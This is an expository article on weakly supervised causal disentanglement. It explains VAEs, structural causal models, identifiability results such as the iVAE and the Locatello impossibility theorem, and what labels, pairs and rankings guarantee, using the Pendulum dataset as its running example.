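# Weakly supervised causal disentanglement: learning causally related latent factors from partial labels

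## Generative models, latent factors and causal graphs

Causal disentanglement is the machine learning problem of recovering the few underlying quantities that produced raw data, such as images, when some of those quantities cause others. It draws on two older subjects. Representation learning trains neural networks to turn thousands of pixel values into a short list of numbers that later tasks can use. Causal inference studies how changing one quantity affects another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, observed that most work on causality starts from variables that a person has already picked out, whereas a camera records only pixels. Weakly supervised methods try to recover the underlying quantities from such data with limited outside help, usually labels for some of them and some knowledge of which ones influence which.

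The toy data set Pendulum illustrates the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built it in *CausalVAE* to test one of the first methods of this kind. Each picture shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The pendulum's angle and the light's position together determine the shadow's length and position. A program samples the two causes independently, each within about 45 degrees of centre, and computes the shadow by projection. The set has about 7,000 pictures of 96 by 96 pixels, each labelled with all four quantities. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still uses it as a benchmark.

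### Latents, encoder and decoder

Factors are the true variables that helped generate the data, such as the four quantities behind a Pendulum picture. A latent is a variable inside a learned model. Ideally, each latent will match one factor, but nothing guarantees this, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

A latent-variable generative model produces a picture in two steps. It draws values for the latents from a fixed or learned distribution, the prior, and then a neural network, the decoder, turns those values into pixels. A second network, the encoder, runs the other way and takes a picture to a distribution over latents that could have produced it. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), trains the two networks together. Write $x$ for the picture, $z$ for the latents, $p(z)$ for the prior, $p(x|z)$ for the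 decoder and $q(z|x)$ for the encoder. For each picture, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term measures how closely the decoder reconstructs the picture from the encoder's latents. With the usual Gaussian decoder, the term is higher when the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values is smaller.

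The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they coincide. It penalises an encoder whose output strays from the prior. For a single latent with a standard Gaussian prior and a Gaussian encoder with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) gives the closed form $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$. An encoder that returns mean 0 and variance 1 for every picture incurs no penalty, but its latent carries no information about the picture. If the encoder places one picture at mean 2 with variance 0.25, the penalty is about 2.3, so this improves the overall objective only if reconstruction improves by more than that. Without the penalty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the model can give each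 input its own narrow, distant region of the latent space. Draws from the prior will then mostly land in gaps between these regions, where the decoder has not been trained.

The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the picture. The gap between the two equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of latents given the picture, so a better encoder tightens the bound. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains this in detail.

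Adversarial training is the main alternative when the prior or decoder is too flexible for a closed formula. An additional network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real pictures paired with the encoder's latents from generated pictures paired with latents drawn from the prior. The other networks learn to make these two kinds of pairs indistinguishable. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) train their method, DEAR, this way in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* and call the decoder a generator.

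The VAE objective doesn't include angles or shadows, so a model can reconstruct every Pendulum image perfectly with latents that mix the four factors. Identifiability theory addresses this problem.

### What counts as disentangled

Shen and colleagues give a definition that is strict enough to check. Let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_m$ be the factors and let $E_i(x)$ be the encoder's value for latent $i$ (its mean, if the encoder is random). The encoder is disentangled if, for every $i$, there is a one-to-one function $g_i$ with

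$$E_i(x) = g_i(\xi_i).$$

A latent equal to minus three times the pendulum angle plus one counts as disentangled, because we can recover the angle from it. The sum of the pendulum angle and the light angle does not, because many pairs of angles give the same sum. The latents may also be in a different order from the factors, but labels usually settle the order because training ties latent 1 to the label for factor 1, and so on.

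The definition does not require the latents to be statistically independent, although much of the earlier work on VAEs pursued disentanglement by pushing latents towards independence. In the Pendulum pictures, the shadow's length depends on the pendulum's angle, so latents that match those two factors must also be statistically dependent. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a representation whose parts are independent need not be causal.

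### Structural causal models

To describe how factors depend on one another, the field borrows the structural causal model (SCM). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as a set of assignments, one per variable, together with a distribution over noise. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, the paper that introduces the method ICM-VAE, write out the Pendulum case. In words:

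- pendulum angle := $f_1(\epsilon_1)$
- light position := $f_2(\epsilon_2)$
- shadow length := $f_3(\text{angle}, \text{light}, \epsilon_3)$
- shadow position := $f_4(\text{angle}, \text{light}, \epsilon_4)$

The sign := means that the angle determines the shadow and not the reverse, whereas an ordinary equation could also be solved for the angle. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives four arrows, two from the pendulum angle and two from the light. The noise terms $\epsilon_i$ stand for everything the model leaves out. The graph is usually assumed to have no cycles, so one can sample by drawing the noise and then computing causes before effects. The noise terms are also usually assumed to be independent of one another, which rules out a hidden common cause of two variables.

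Under these assumptions the joint distribution splits into one piece per variable:

$$p(\text{angle})\;p(\text{light})\;p(\text{length}\mid\text{angle},\text{light})\;p(\text{position}\mid\text{angle},\text{light}).$$

Each piece is a mechanism. The same distribution can be split in many other ways, such as by starting with the shadow's position and then conditioning the angle on it. Those splits are equally correct mathematically, but their pieces do not correspond to anything that happens in the scene.

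The causal split matters because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues state as the claim that the process generating a system's variables consists of modules that "do not inform or influence each other". They give the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ. But the physical mechanism that produces temperature from altitude is much the same in both countries. Someone who instead models temperature first, and then altitude given temperature, has to relearn both parts when moving from one country to the other. The principle applies to mechanisms, so the variables themselves can still depend on each other, as altitude and temperature do.

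*Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues for treating non-influence and non-information as separate principles. Non-influence means that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Non-information means that learning one mechanism tells you nothing about another. This second claim is less certain, because similar objects tend to share causal properties. Pendulum is arguably a counterexample, since the same geometry of light rays determines both the length and the position of the shadow, so knowing one rule tells you a good deal about the other. Even non-influence depends on which change is made, because lowering the ground on which the shadow falls would alter both rules.

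### Three ways to change a picture

Suppose a trained model has disentangled latents for Pendulum. A request to see the pendulum at a different angle can be interpreted in three ways, each producing a different picture.

A latent traversal changes the latent for the pendulum's angle, holds the other three latents fixed and decodes the result. If the latents are disentangled, the pendulum moves but its shadow does not. This image is physically impossible, which makes the traversal a good diagnostic. Shen and colleagues note that it amounts to intervening on every variable while varying only one. In their experiments, changing the angle latent in DEAR moved only the pendulum. In a supervised β-VAE, which used the same labels but an independent prior, it also changed the shadow's length, so the baseline's latent was entangled.

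An intervention on the angle replaces its assignment with a constant, written do(angle = c), and leaves the other assignments alone. The model then recomputes everything downstream, including the shadow. The effect runs only along the arrows. In an example from Yang and colleagues, intervening on the shadow removes it from the picture while the pendulum and the light remain. A purely statistical model has no such one-way rule, because correlation is symmetric. According to *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods* (2022), changing the shadow's position without causal structure would probably move the sun to match. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, a survey of causal generative models by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), also includes soft interventions, which alter how a variable depends on its causes without cutting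 the dependence.

A counterfactual asks what this particular picture would have looked like had the angle been different. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from what was actually there.
2. Action: replace the assignment for the angle.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables with the inferred noise.

An example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen shows how a counterfactual differs from an intervention. Let $Y := 3X + U$, where $X$ and $U$ are standard Gaussian noise. Suppose we observe $X = 2$ and $Y = 6.5$, so $U$ must have been 0.5. Had $X$ been 1, $Y$ would have been exactly 3.5. The intervention do($X=1$) doesn't use the observation, so it gives a distribution for $Y$, which is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1.

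In Pendulum, do(angle = c) describes a population of pictures in which the program sets the light's position as usual. A counterfactual changes the angle in one picture while keeping the light's position and any noise that affected the shadow (the original pictures have no such noise, since a formula fixes the shadow). DEAR can do either, because after changing a latent, the user can keep the inferred noise or draw new noise. Papers in this area often use "counterfactual image" loosely, for any picture that an edited latent produces. But a counterfactual requires the assignments, including the noise, while an intervention requires only the conditional distributions. Outside a simulator, nobody can check a counterfactual by rerunning the same case with the same noise.

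### Why anyone wants such latents

Controllable generation is the most direct use. A model with separate latents and a graph between them can produce a face that smiles with its mouth closed (a traversal) or one whose mouth opens because it smiles (an intervention). Researchers are now interested in the same ability for world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) argues that when latents are entangled, intervening on one action can disturb the entire predicted state. For this reason, *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds CausalVAE's causal layer to a world model.

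Researchers hope that a predictor built on causes will be robust, meaning that it will keep working when conditions change. Shen and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. They made an artificial target from six attributes and built the training set so that the target agreed with an irrelevant attribute, an open mouth, in 80 percent of examples. In the test set the two agreed only about half the time. An ordinary classifier reached 82 percent accuracy on average but 59 percent on the worst-affected group of pictures. A classifier using DEAR's latents reached 84 percent on average and 76 percent on its worst group. The extra labels do not explain the gap, because a network that also learned to predict the factor labels still reached only 59 percent on its worst group. A causal prior is not sufficient on its own either, since a supervised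 version of GraphVAE, an older model with a graph among its latents, had the same labels and graph as DEAR but reached only 51 percent.

The third motive is explanation. If one latent tracks only the shadow's length, an engineer can vary it and see whether a classifier's output changes. Varying an entangled latent changes several things in the picture at once, so the engineer learns almost nothing about the shadow's effect.

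All of this assumes latents that match the factors, but the training data do not contain the factors. A Pendulum picture is 36,864 numbers (96 by 96 pixels in four channels). The learner receives pixels and some labels, but not the noise terms or the mechanisms. CausalVAE uses four labels for every picture, while Shen and colleagues report that DEAR stays competitive with around 100 labelled samples. DEAR and ICM-VAE are also given information about the causal graph. The problem is to learn from these inputs latents that each match one factor, and perhaps the mechanisms that connect them.

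## Identifiability, and why unlabelled data do not determine the factors

The Pendulum factors are identifiable if the images are enough to determine them. We need to check this before asking how well a network recovers the factors. Identifiability depends on the model family and the data distribution, so a bigger network or longer training doesn't change it.

Write $\theta$ for everything a generative model specifies, here its decoder and its prior, and $p_\theta(x)$ for the distribution of pictures it produces. Ideally, two models that produce the same distribution of pictures would have to be the same model. Deep generative models almost never meet that standard, so Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, relax it. They call a family identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if

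$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\tilde\theta}(x)\ \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta\sim\tilde\theta .$$

The relation $\sim$ specifies which differences we ignore. The guarantee applies to a learner that fits the data distribution perfectly, which in practice requires unlimited data and a model family that contains the true process.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) states the same idea in terms of latents. Generating a picture from the true factors and encoding it with the learned encoder gives some function $h$ of the factors. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of functions if $h$ belongs to that class.

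### Four degrees of recovery

Let $a$ be the pendulum's angle and $l$ the light's position. The table shows what a learner might return under each of the usual classes.

| Recovery up to | Example of the two latents | Disentangled? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | $(3l,\ -2a)$ | Yes |
| Reordering and an invertible change of each factor | $(l^3,\ \tanh a)$ | Yes |
| Invertible linear mixing | $(a+l,\ a-l)$ | No |
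| Blocks, with $a$ and $l$ in one block | distance and direction of the point $(a,l)$ from the origin | Only from factors outside the block |

Elementwise recovery, the second row, matches the earlier definition of disentanglement. It does not preserve scale, so equal steps in $l^3$ are not equal steps in the light's position.

Linear mixing preserves all the information but does not disentangle the factors, because changing $a$ moves both latents. This failure is fairly mild, since a linear regression on some labelled examples can undo the mixing, and so can a linear unmixing method if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

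Recovery by blocks is weaker in a different way, because the learner separates one group of factors from another, but the factors within a group can still be mixed by any invertible function, including a nonlinear one. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* describes it as often the more realistic goal. If the two causes in Pendulum form one block and the two shadow variables another, an engineer could tell that a latent concerns the shadow, but not whether it concerns the shadow's length or position.

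### Rotating two Gaussian factors

The simplest proof that pictures alone are not enough needs two factors and a rotation. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and a decoder $f$ turns them into pictures. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z'_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves this distance, so $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second model can use the same prior and a decoder $f'$ that rotates its input back by 45 degrees and then applies $f$. A picture with factors $(1,1)$ in the first model has latents $(1.41,0)$ in the second, because $f'(1.41,0) = f(1,1)$. Every picture has such a match, so the two models assign the same probability to any data set.

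Their latents still mean different things. Raising $z'_1$ by 1 raises $z_1$ and $z_2$ by 0.71 each, so a traversal in the second model would move the pendulum and the light together. Any other rotation angle works equally well, so there are infinitely many rival models. As Khemakhem and colleagues point out, the first layer of a neural network can absorb the rotation, so the rival decoder is no more complicated than the original. This problem arises by default in a VAE, because its usual prior is an independent standard Gaussian.

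### The general result

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. When the mixing is linear, the ambiguity comes from the Gaussian's rotational symmetry, and the signals are identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. When the mixing is nonlinear, the signals are not identifiable from independence alone, even if none is Gaussian. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes a construction from 1999 that takes any two observed variables and produces a function of both that is independent of the first. If independence were the only criterion, a single pixel would therefore qualify as an underlying factor, which is absurd.

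Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. Take two or more independent factors with any density. There are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while every component of $f(z)$ depends on every factor almost everywhere. The construction reduces the general case to the rotation:

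1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable to a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Two uniform factors with values $(0.5, 0.9)$ become $(0, 1.28)$ as Gaussians, $(0.91, 0.91)$ after the 45-degree rotation, and $(0.82, 0.82)$ as uniform variables again. If only the first factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, both latents change, to $(0.97, 0.50)$. The latents are nevertheless still independent and uniform.

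The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend further. In their supplement, Khemakhem and colleagues give a proof, adapted from the 1999 work, that covers any distribution. The proof converts dependent factors into Gaussians one at a time, making each independent of those before it, then rotates the Gaussians and reverses the conversion. So even with a causal prior, a model without labels or some restriction on the decoder has entangled alternatives that fit the data equally well, just as a model with independent factors does.

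### A test on 12,000 models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary models doesn't rule out success on real images, which might have structure that methods can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training six variants of the VAE, each with an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The best known, the β-VAE, multiplies the divergence term of the VAE objective by a constant. They used seven image data sets, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for more than 12,000 models, and scored each model against the true factors.

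The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed, which determines the chance elements of initialisation and training. Runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one because they had a better seed.

Scores available without labels, such as reconstruction error or the evidence lower bound, did not reliably track disentanglement, so they could not be relied on to identify the runs that had succeeded by luck. Tuning settings on a labelled data set and reusing them on another did not help much either. Settings chosen with one metric on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7 percent of the time on the same data set and metric with a new seed. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to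 54.9 percent, barely better than chance, when the metric also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later account of the work, adds that a representation can count as disentangled under one metric but not under another.

The study fixed its six penalty strengths in advance, so finer tuning might have helped some methods. But benchmarks of this kind usually sample their factors independently, which makes the task easier for methods that push latents towards independence. In practice, the results mean that labels are needed, if only to pick the right model. This finding motivated later experiments with small numbers of labels.

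### Restricting the decoder instead

Some of the runs did score well, although the rotation argument seems to rule this out. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, attribute this to the standard VAE encoder, which adds uncorrelated noise to the latents. Two models related by a rotation assign the same probability to the pictures, but an encoder limited to this kind of noise may fit one better than the other, so their evidence lower bounds can differ. Earlier proofs had shown that the restriction pushes the decoder towards orthogonality, meaning that a small change in one latent alters the pixels in a direction perpendicular to the change produced by any other latent.

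To test the explanation, Simon and colleagues replaced the β-VAE's encoder noise with a more flexible distribution and kept everything else the same. The model's score on a common measure of disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one data set and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another. The flexible version can match the independent prior more closely, so it should have scored at least as well if independence were what mattered.

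They also prove that orthogonality can replace supervision. If the decoder is orthogonal in this sense, meets some smoothness conditions, and every combination of factor values can occur, then the factors are identifiable up to reordering and a separate transformation of each factor, even when they are statistically dependent. This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows arbitrary decoders. In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, models trained with an orthogonality penalty came close to recovering the factors perfectly, while unconstrained models fitted the data equally well but failed to recover them.

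Causally related factors can meet the requirement that all combinations occur if they are only correlated, but not if a strict law ties them together. In the original Pendulum pictures, a given angle and light position allow exactly one shadow, so most combinations of the four factors never appear. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the four factors have an effective dimensionality of two.

Another approach also restricts the factors' distribution. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, assume independent factors whose densities have a sharp corner, like the peak of the Laplace distribution. They also require the decoder to be real analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. The corners lie along the axes. A 45-degree rotation would move them onto the diagonals, and no analytic change of variables can smooth them away there and recreate them on the axes. The only other models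 that fit the data equally well are therefore those that reorder, flip or shift the factors. However, on a bounded region, flexible analytic networks can approximate the counterexamples that this assumption excludes as closely as one likes. Manring and Huang concede that their guarantee is therefore of no practical use for some bounded distributions.

### The identifiable VAE

The more common remedy leaves the decoder almost unrestricted and requires an additional observation, usually an auxiliary variable $u$ such as a time index, an experimental condition or a class label. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that extra structure of some kind is needed to restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved a general identifiability theorem using $u$, with a classifier trained to distinguish real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs with $u$ shuffled. Khemakhem and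 colleagues then applied the idea to the VAE, producing the identifiable VAE (iVAE).

Their change to the model is small. In place of a fixed prior $p(z)$, the iVAE has a prior that depends on $u$:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

This is an exponential family, a form that includes most textbook distributions. Each of the $n$ latents has $k$ statistics $T_{ij}$, which are fixed functions of the latent, and $k$ parameters $\lambda_{ij}$, which vary with $u$. $Q_i$ does not depend on $u$, and $Z_i$ makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ both vary with $u$, the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$, and the parameters are $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$.

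The theorem needs a decoder that never maps two different sets of latents to the same noiseless picture, along with technical conditions on the noise and the statistics. Most of the work is done by a further condition, often called sufficient variability. There must be $nk+1$ values of $u$, say $u_0,\dots,u_{nk}$, for which the matrix

$$L=\big(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\ \dots,\ \lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\big)$$

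is invertible. In words, $u$ has to change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. Two factors with one varying parameter each need at least three values of $u$, so a single yes-or-no label falls short. Four Gaussian factors with varying means and variances need nine.

An example adapted from Khemakhem and colleagues shows what the condition rules out. Let two Gaussian factors have mean zero and variances $u$ and $u^2$. For $u=1,2,3$ the parameter pairs are $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, $(-\tfrac14,-\tfrac18)$ and $(-\tfrac16,-\tfrac1{18})$. Subtracting the first pair from the others gives the columns of $L$, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac38)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac49)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so $L$ is invertible. At $u=2$ the variances are 2 and 4, and the 45-degree rotation that was undetectable before now produces latents with a correlation of one third, which the prior does not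 allow. If both variances were equal to $u$, the columns would be parallel, the joint distribution of the factors would be round at every value of $u$, and the rotation would be undetectable.

The proof compares two models that agree on $p(x\mid u)$ for every $u$. It first strips out the observation noise, leaving two equal noiseless densities. Next, it takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for $u_0$ from the equation for each other value. The awkward terms, which record how each decoder stretches space, depend on $x$ but not on $u$, so they cancel. What remains is a set of linear equations in the statistics, and inverting $L$ gives

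$$T(z)=A\,\tilde T(\tilde z)+c,$$

where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the two models' latents for the same picture. The last step shows that $A$ is invertible. So an arbitrary nonlinear ambiguity has shrunk to a linear one, between the statistics of the latents.

### When linear mixing remains

If the matrix $A$ has no particular structure, the latents remain entangled. Khemakhem and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which $A$ reduces to a reordering, so that each recovered latent depends on only one true latent. The first requires at least two statistics per latent, as with Gaussians whose means and variances both vary. The second allows a single statistic per latent if it is not monotonic, such as $z^2$ when only the variance varies. Both also require mild smoothness conditions.

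Gaussian factors meet neither set if only their means vary, and the linear mixing is then unavoidable. If each factor has variance 1 and $u$ only shifts the means, the factors form a round cloud for each value of $u$, with a centre that depends on $u$. Rotating the latents and all the centres together gives another set of round clouds. The model lets the means be any function of $u$, so the rotated version is as admissible as the original. This case is easy to run into because a Gaussian prior with a learned mean and a fixed variance is a natural choice when conditioning on labels.

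Khemakhem and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data. They generated five sources over 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, changed the sources' distributions from segment to segment, and mixed the sources with a neural network. With the segment number as $u$, the iVAE reached an average correlation above 0.95 between each true source and its matched latent. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement, none of which used the segment number, failed to recover the sources. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's conditions by construction, so the results show that the method can recover the sources when those conditions hold, but not how often real data meet them.

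The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, an encoder flexible enough to represent the exact distribution of latents given a picture, and training that finds the best solution. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither this theorem nor its predecessor establishes how many samples are enough. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that the result extends to discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

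For causally related factors, the main obstacle is that the prior is a product, which makes the factors independent once $u$ is known. They can still be dependent overall, but only if $u$ accounts for all of the dependence. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example in which two signals are each a function of the same $u$ plus separate noise, so they are correlated overall but independent at any fixed $u$. But in Pendulum, if $u$ were the hour of the day and shifted the light, the pendulum's angle would still affect the shadow's length within any one hour. The theorem therefore covers factors that share an observed cause, but not factors that cause one another. ICM-VAE extends it to priors in which one factor depends on others, and another group of theorems relies on interventions instead of an auxiliary label.

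## Kinds of partial supervision

The auxiliary variable in the iVAE is one way to add information to unlabelled pictures. Papers on disentanglement use "partial labels" and "weak supervision" to refer to several other ways, and these support different conclusions. *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement* (Valenti and Bacciu, 2022) sorts earlier methods into those that label every factor on a few examples, those that label only some of the factors, and those that use relations between examples. Causal methods also use knowledge about which factors influence which.

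### What each kind supplies

Suppose an annotator labels all four Pendulum factors, but only on 100 pictures. Each latent then has a known factor to match, and the unlabelled pictures still help train the encoder and decoder. However, the encoder may generalise badly from so small a labelled sample.

The annotator could instead record the pendulum's angle on every picture but never the light's position. This gives the joint distribution of pictures and angles, but nothing that singles out the light. Collecting more pictures labeled this way doesn't help, because they also lack the light's position.

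Labels can also be noisy or coarse. If a label is correct 90 percent of the time and otherwise random, its average over many similar pictures is 0.9 times the true value plus a constant. This average still rises with the factor, so enough data can overcome the noise. Averaging can't recover the detail lost in coarse labels. If the annotator sorts angles into five bins, two angles in the same bin get the same label, and the model has to learn the difference between them by reconstructing the pictures.

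An auxiliary variable, such as the hour of the day, needn't say anything about what the factors are.

Causal knowledge can be supplied, from strongest to weakest, as the true graph, a supergraph or an ordering. A supergraph contains every true arrow and perhaps some false ones. An ordering lists causes before their effects, so it allows an arrow from each factor to every later one, or $m(m-1)/2$ arrows for $m$ factors. For Pendulum, the ordering angle, light, shadow position, shadow length allows six arrows, of which four are real. Extra arrows are safer than missing ones because a model can learn to give a false arrow zero weight, but it cannot use a true arrow that the supplied graph leaves out.

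### Naming a factor or only making it vary

Only some of these kinds of information tie a particular latent to a particular factor. The difference shows when the latents for the pendulum and the light are swapped throughout a model. The swapped model fits badly if the training data include labels for the angle, but just as well as the original if they include only the hour of the day. The iVAE theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the latents only in an arbitrary order, and someone has to inspect traversals or use a few labels to find out which latent represents which factor.

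The Pendulum graph also doesn't distinguish its two causes. Both have arrows to the shadow's length and position, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

The same labels can serve both purposes. ICM-VAE treats its labels as an auxiliary variable, but the label for factor $i$ enters only latent $i$'s part of the prior, so it also determines which factor that latent represents. Shen and colleagues describe DEAR's labels as more direct and somewhat stronger supervision than the iVAE's auxiliary variable. However, DEAR needs labels for only some images, while the iVAE needs its auxiliary variable for all of them.

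Supervision can also name a factor without giving its value. Two photographs of different people wearing the same glasses show what "glasses" refers to, even without a scale for styles of glasses.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what several such forms of supervision can establish. They split disentanglement into two properties. A latent is consistent with a factor if fixing the latent also fixes the factor, whatever values the other latents take. It is restricted to the factor if changing the latent while holding the others fixed changes no other factor.

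Let $I$ be a set of factors and $\setminus I$ the remaining ones. Let $g$ be the decoder and $e^*_I$ a perfect measurement of the factors in $I$ from a picture. Consistency, written $C(I)$, means that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_I\big(g(z_I,z_{\setminus I})\big)-e^*_I\big(g(z_I,z'_{\setminus I})\big)\big\|^2=0,$$

where $z_{\setminus I}$ and $z'_{\setminus I}$ are two independent draws of the other latents given $z_I$. Restrictiveness, $R(I)$, reverses the roles: it redraws $z_I$, holds $z_{\setminus I}$ fixed and measures the factors outside $I$.

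Two small models show the difference between consistency and restrictiveness. In the first, the decoder draws the pendulum at angle $z_1$ and the light at position $z_1+z_2$. Latent 1 is consistent with the angle because its value gives the angle, but raising it also moves the light. In the second, the pendulum's angle is $z_1+z_2$ and the light's position is $z_2$. Raising latent 1 moves only the pendulum, so the latent is restricted to the angle, but its value doesn't give the angle, which also depends on $z_2$. Shu and colleagues say that a latent disentangles a factor when it has both properties.

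Because both properties redraw latents from their conditional distributions, they also work for dependent factors.

The two properties follow a few rules, which Shu and colleagues call a calculus:

- $C(I)$ holds exactly when $R(\setminus I)$ holds.
- $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ together imply $C(I\cup J)$ and $C(I\cap J)$, and the same goes for $R$.
- Neither $C(I)$ nor $R(I)$ implies the other.
- If every single factor has one of the properties, every factor has both.

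The last rule follows from the others. With three factors, $C(2)$ and $C(3)$ give $C(\{2,3\})$, which is the same as $R(1)$. Together, $C(1)$ and $R(1)$ disentangle factor 1, and the same argument works for the other two. The rule also explains why the earlier definition of a disentangled encoder didn't mention control. If the latents cover all the factors and each is an invertible function of its own factor, changing one latent cannot affect another factor.

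The theory assumes that a picture determines its factors exactly and that continuous factors have a joint density. The original Pendulum pictures fail the density condition because the shadow is an exact function of its causes. Shen and colleagues' version avoids this by adding noise to the shadow. Some of the rules also require the possible combinations of factor values to be connected, meaning that one can get from any combination to any other by changing either factors in $I$ or factors in $J$ at each step, without passing through an impossible combination.

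### What labels, pairs and rankings guarantee

Shu and colleagues apply the calculus to three forms of supervision. In restricted labelling, each picture comes with the values of some factors. In match pairing, two pictures share the values of a known set of factors, but those values are not given. In rank pairing, two pictures are drawn independently, and a label shows which has more of one factor. They also distinguish two special cases of match pairing, one in which only one factor stays the same and one in which only one changes.

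| Supervision on one factor | What the learner receives | Guaranteed property |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | A picture and the factor's value | Consistency |
| Share pairing | Two pictures that share only this factor | Consistency |
| Change pairing | Two pictures that differ only in this factor | Restrictiveness |
| Rank pairing | Two pictures and which has the larger value | Consistency |

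The guarantees assume that the trained model exactly reproduces the distribution of everything the learner receives. For labels, the proof uses the fact that measuring the labelled factor in a real picture always gives its label. If generated pictures and the latent matched to the label have the same joint distribution as real pictures and labels, then measuring the factor in a generated picture must always give that latent's value. The other latents therefore have no effect on the factor.

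This argument does not rule out the labelled latent affecting other factors, and Shu and colleagues give an example in which it does. Factor 1 is an angle, uniform over a full turn, while factors 2 and 3 are the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from a disc. The observation consists of all three numbers. Another model passes $z_1$ through unchanged but rotates the point $(z_2,z_3)$ by the angle $z_1$. Rotation leaves the uniform distribution on the disc unchanged, so this model matches the data and the labels for factor 1 perfectly. But if $(z_2,z_3)=(0.5,0)$, raising $z_1$ from zero to a quarter turn moves the point from $(0.5,0)$ to $(0,0.5)$, so the labelled latent is consistent with its factor but not restricted to it.

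This undermines a common approach to separating content from style. Suppose a data set of handwritten digits has labels for the digit in each picture but not for the handwriting. The labels guarantee that changing the style latents never changes the digit, but not that changing the digit latent preserves the handwriting, or that two pictures with the same style latents are in the same handwriting. Labelling only style creates the same problem in reverse. Adding pairs of different digits in the same handwriting would supply the missing guarantee.

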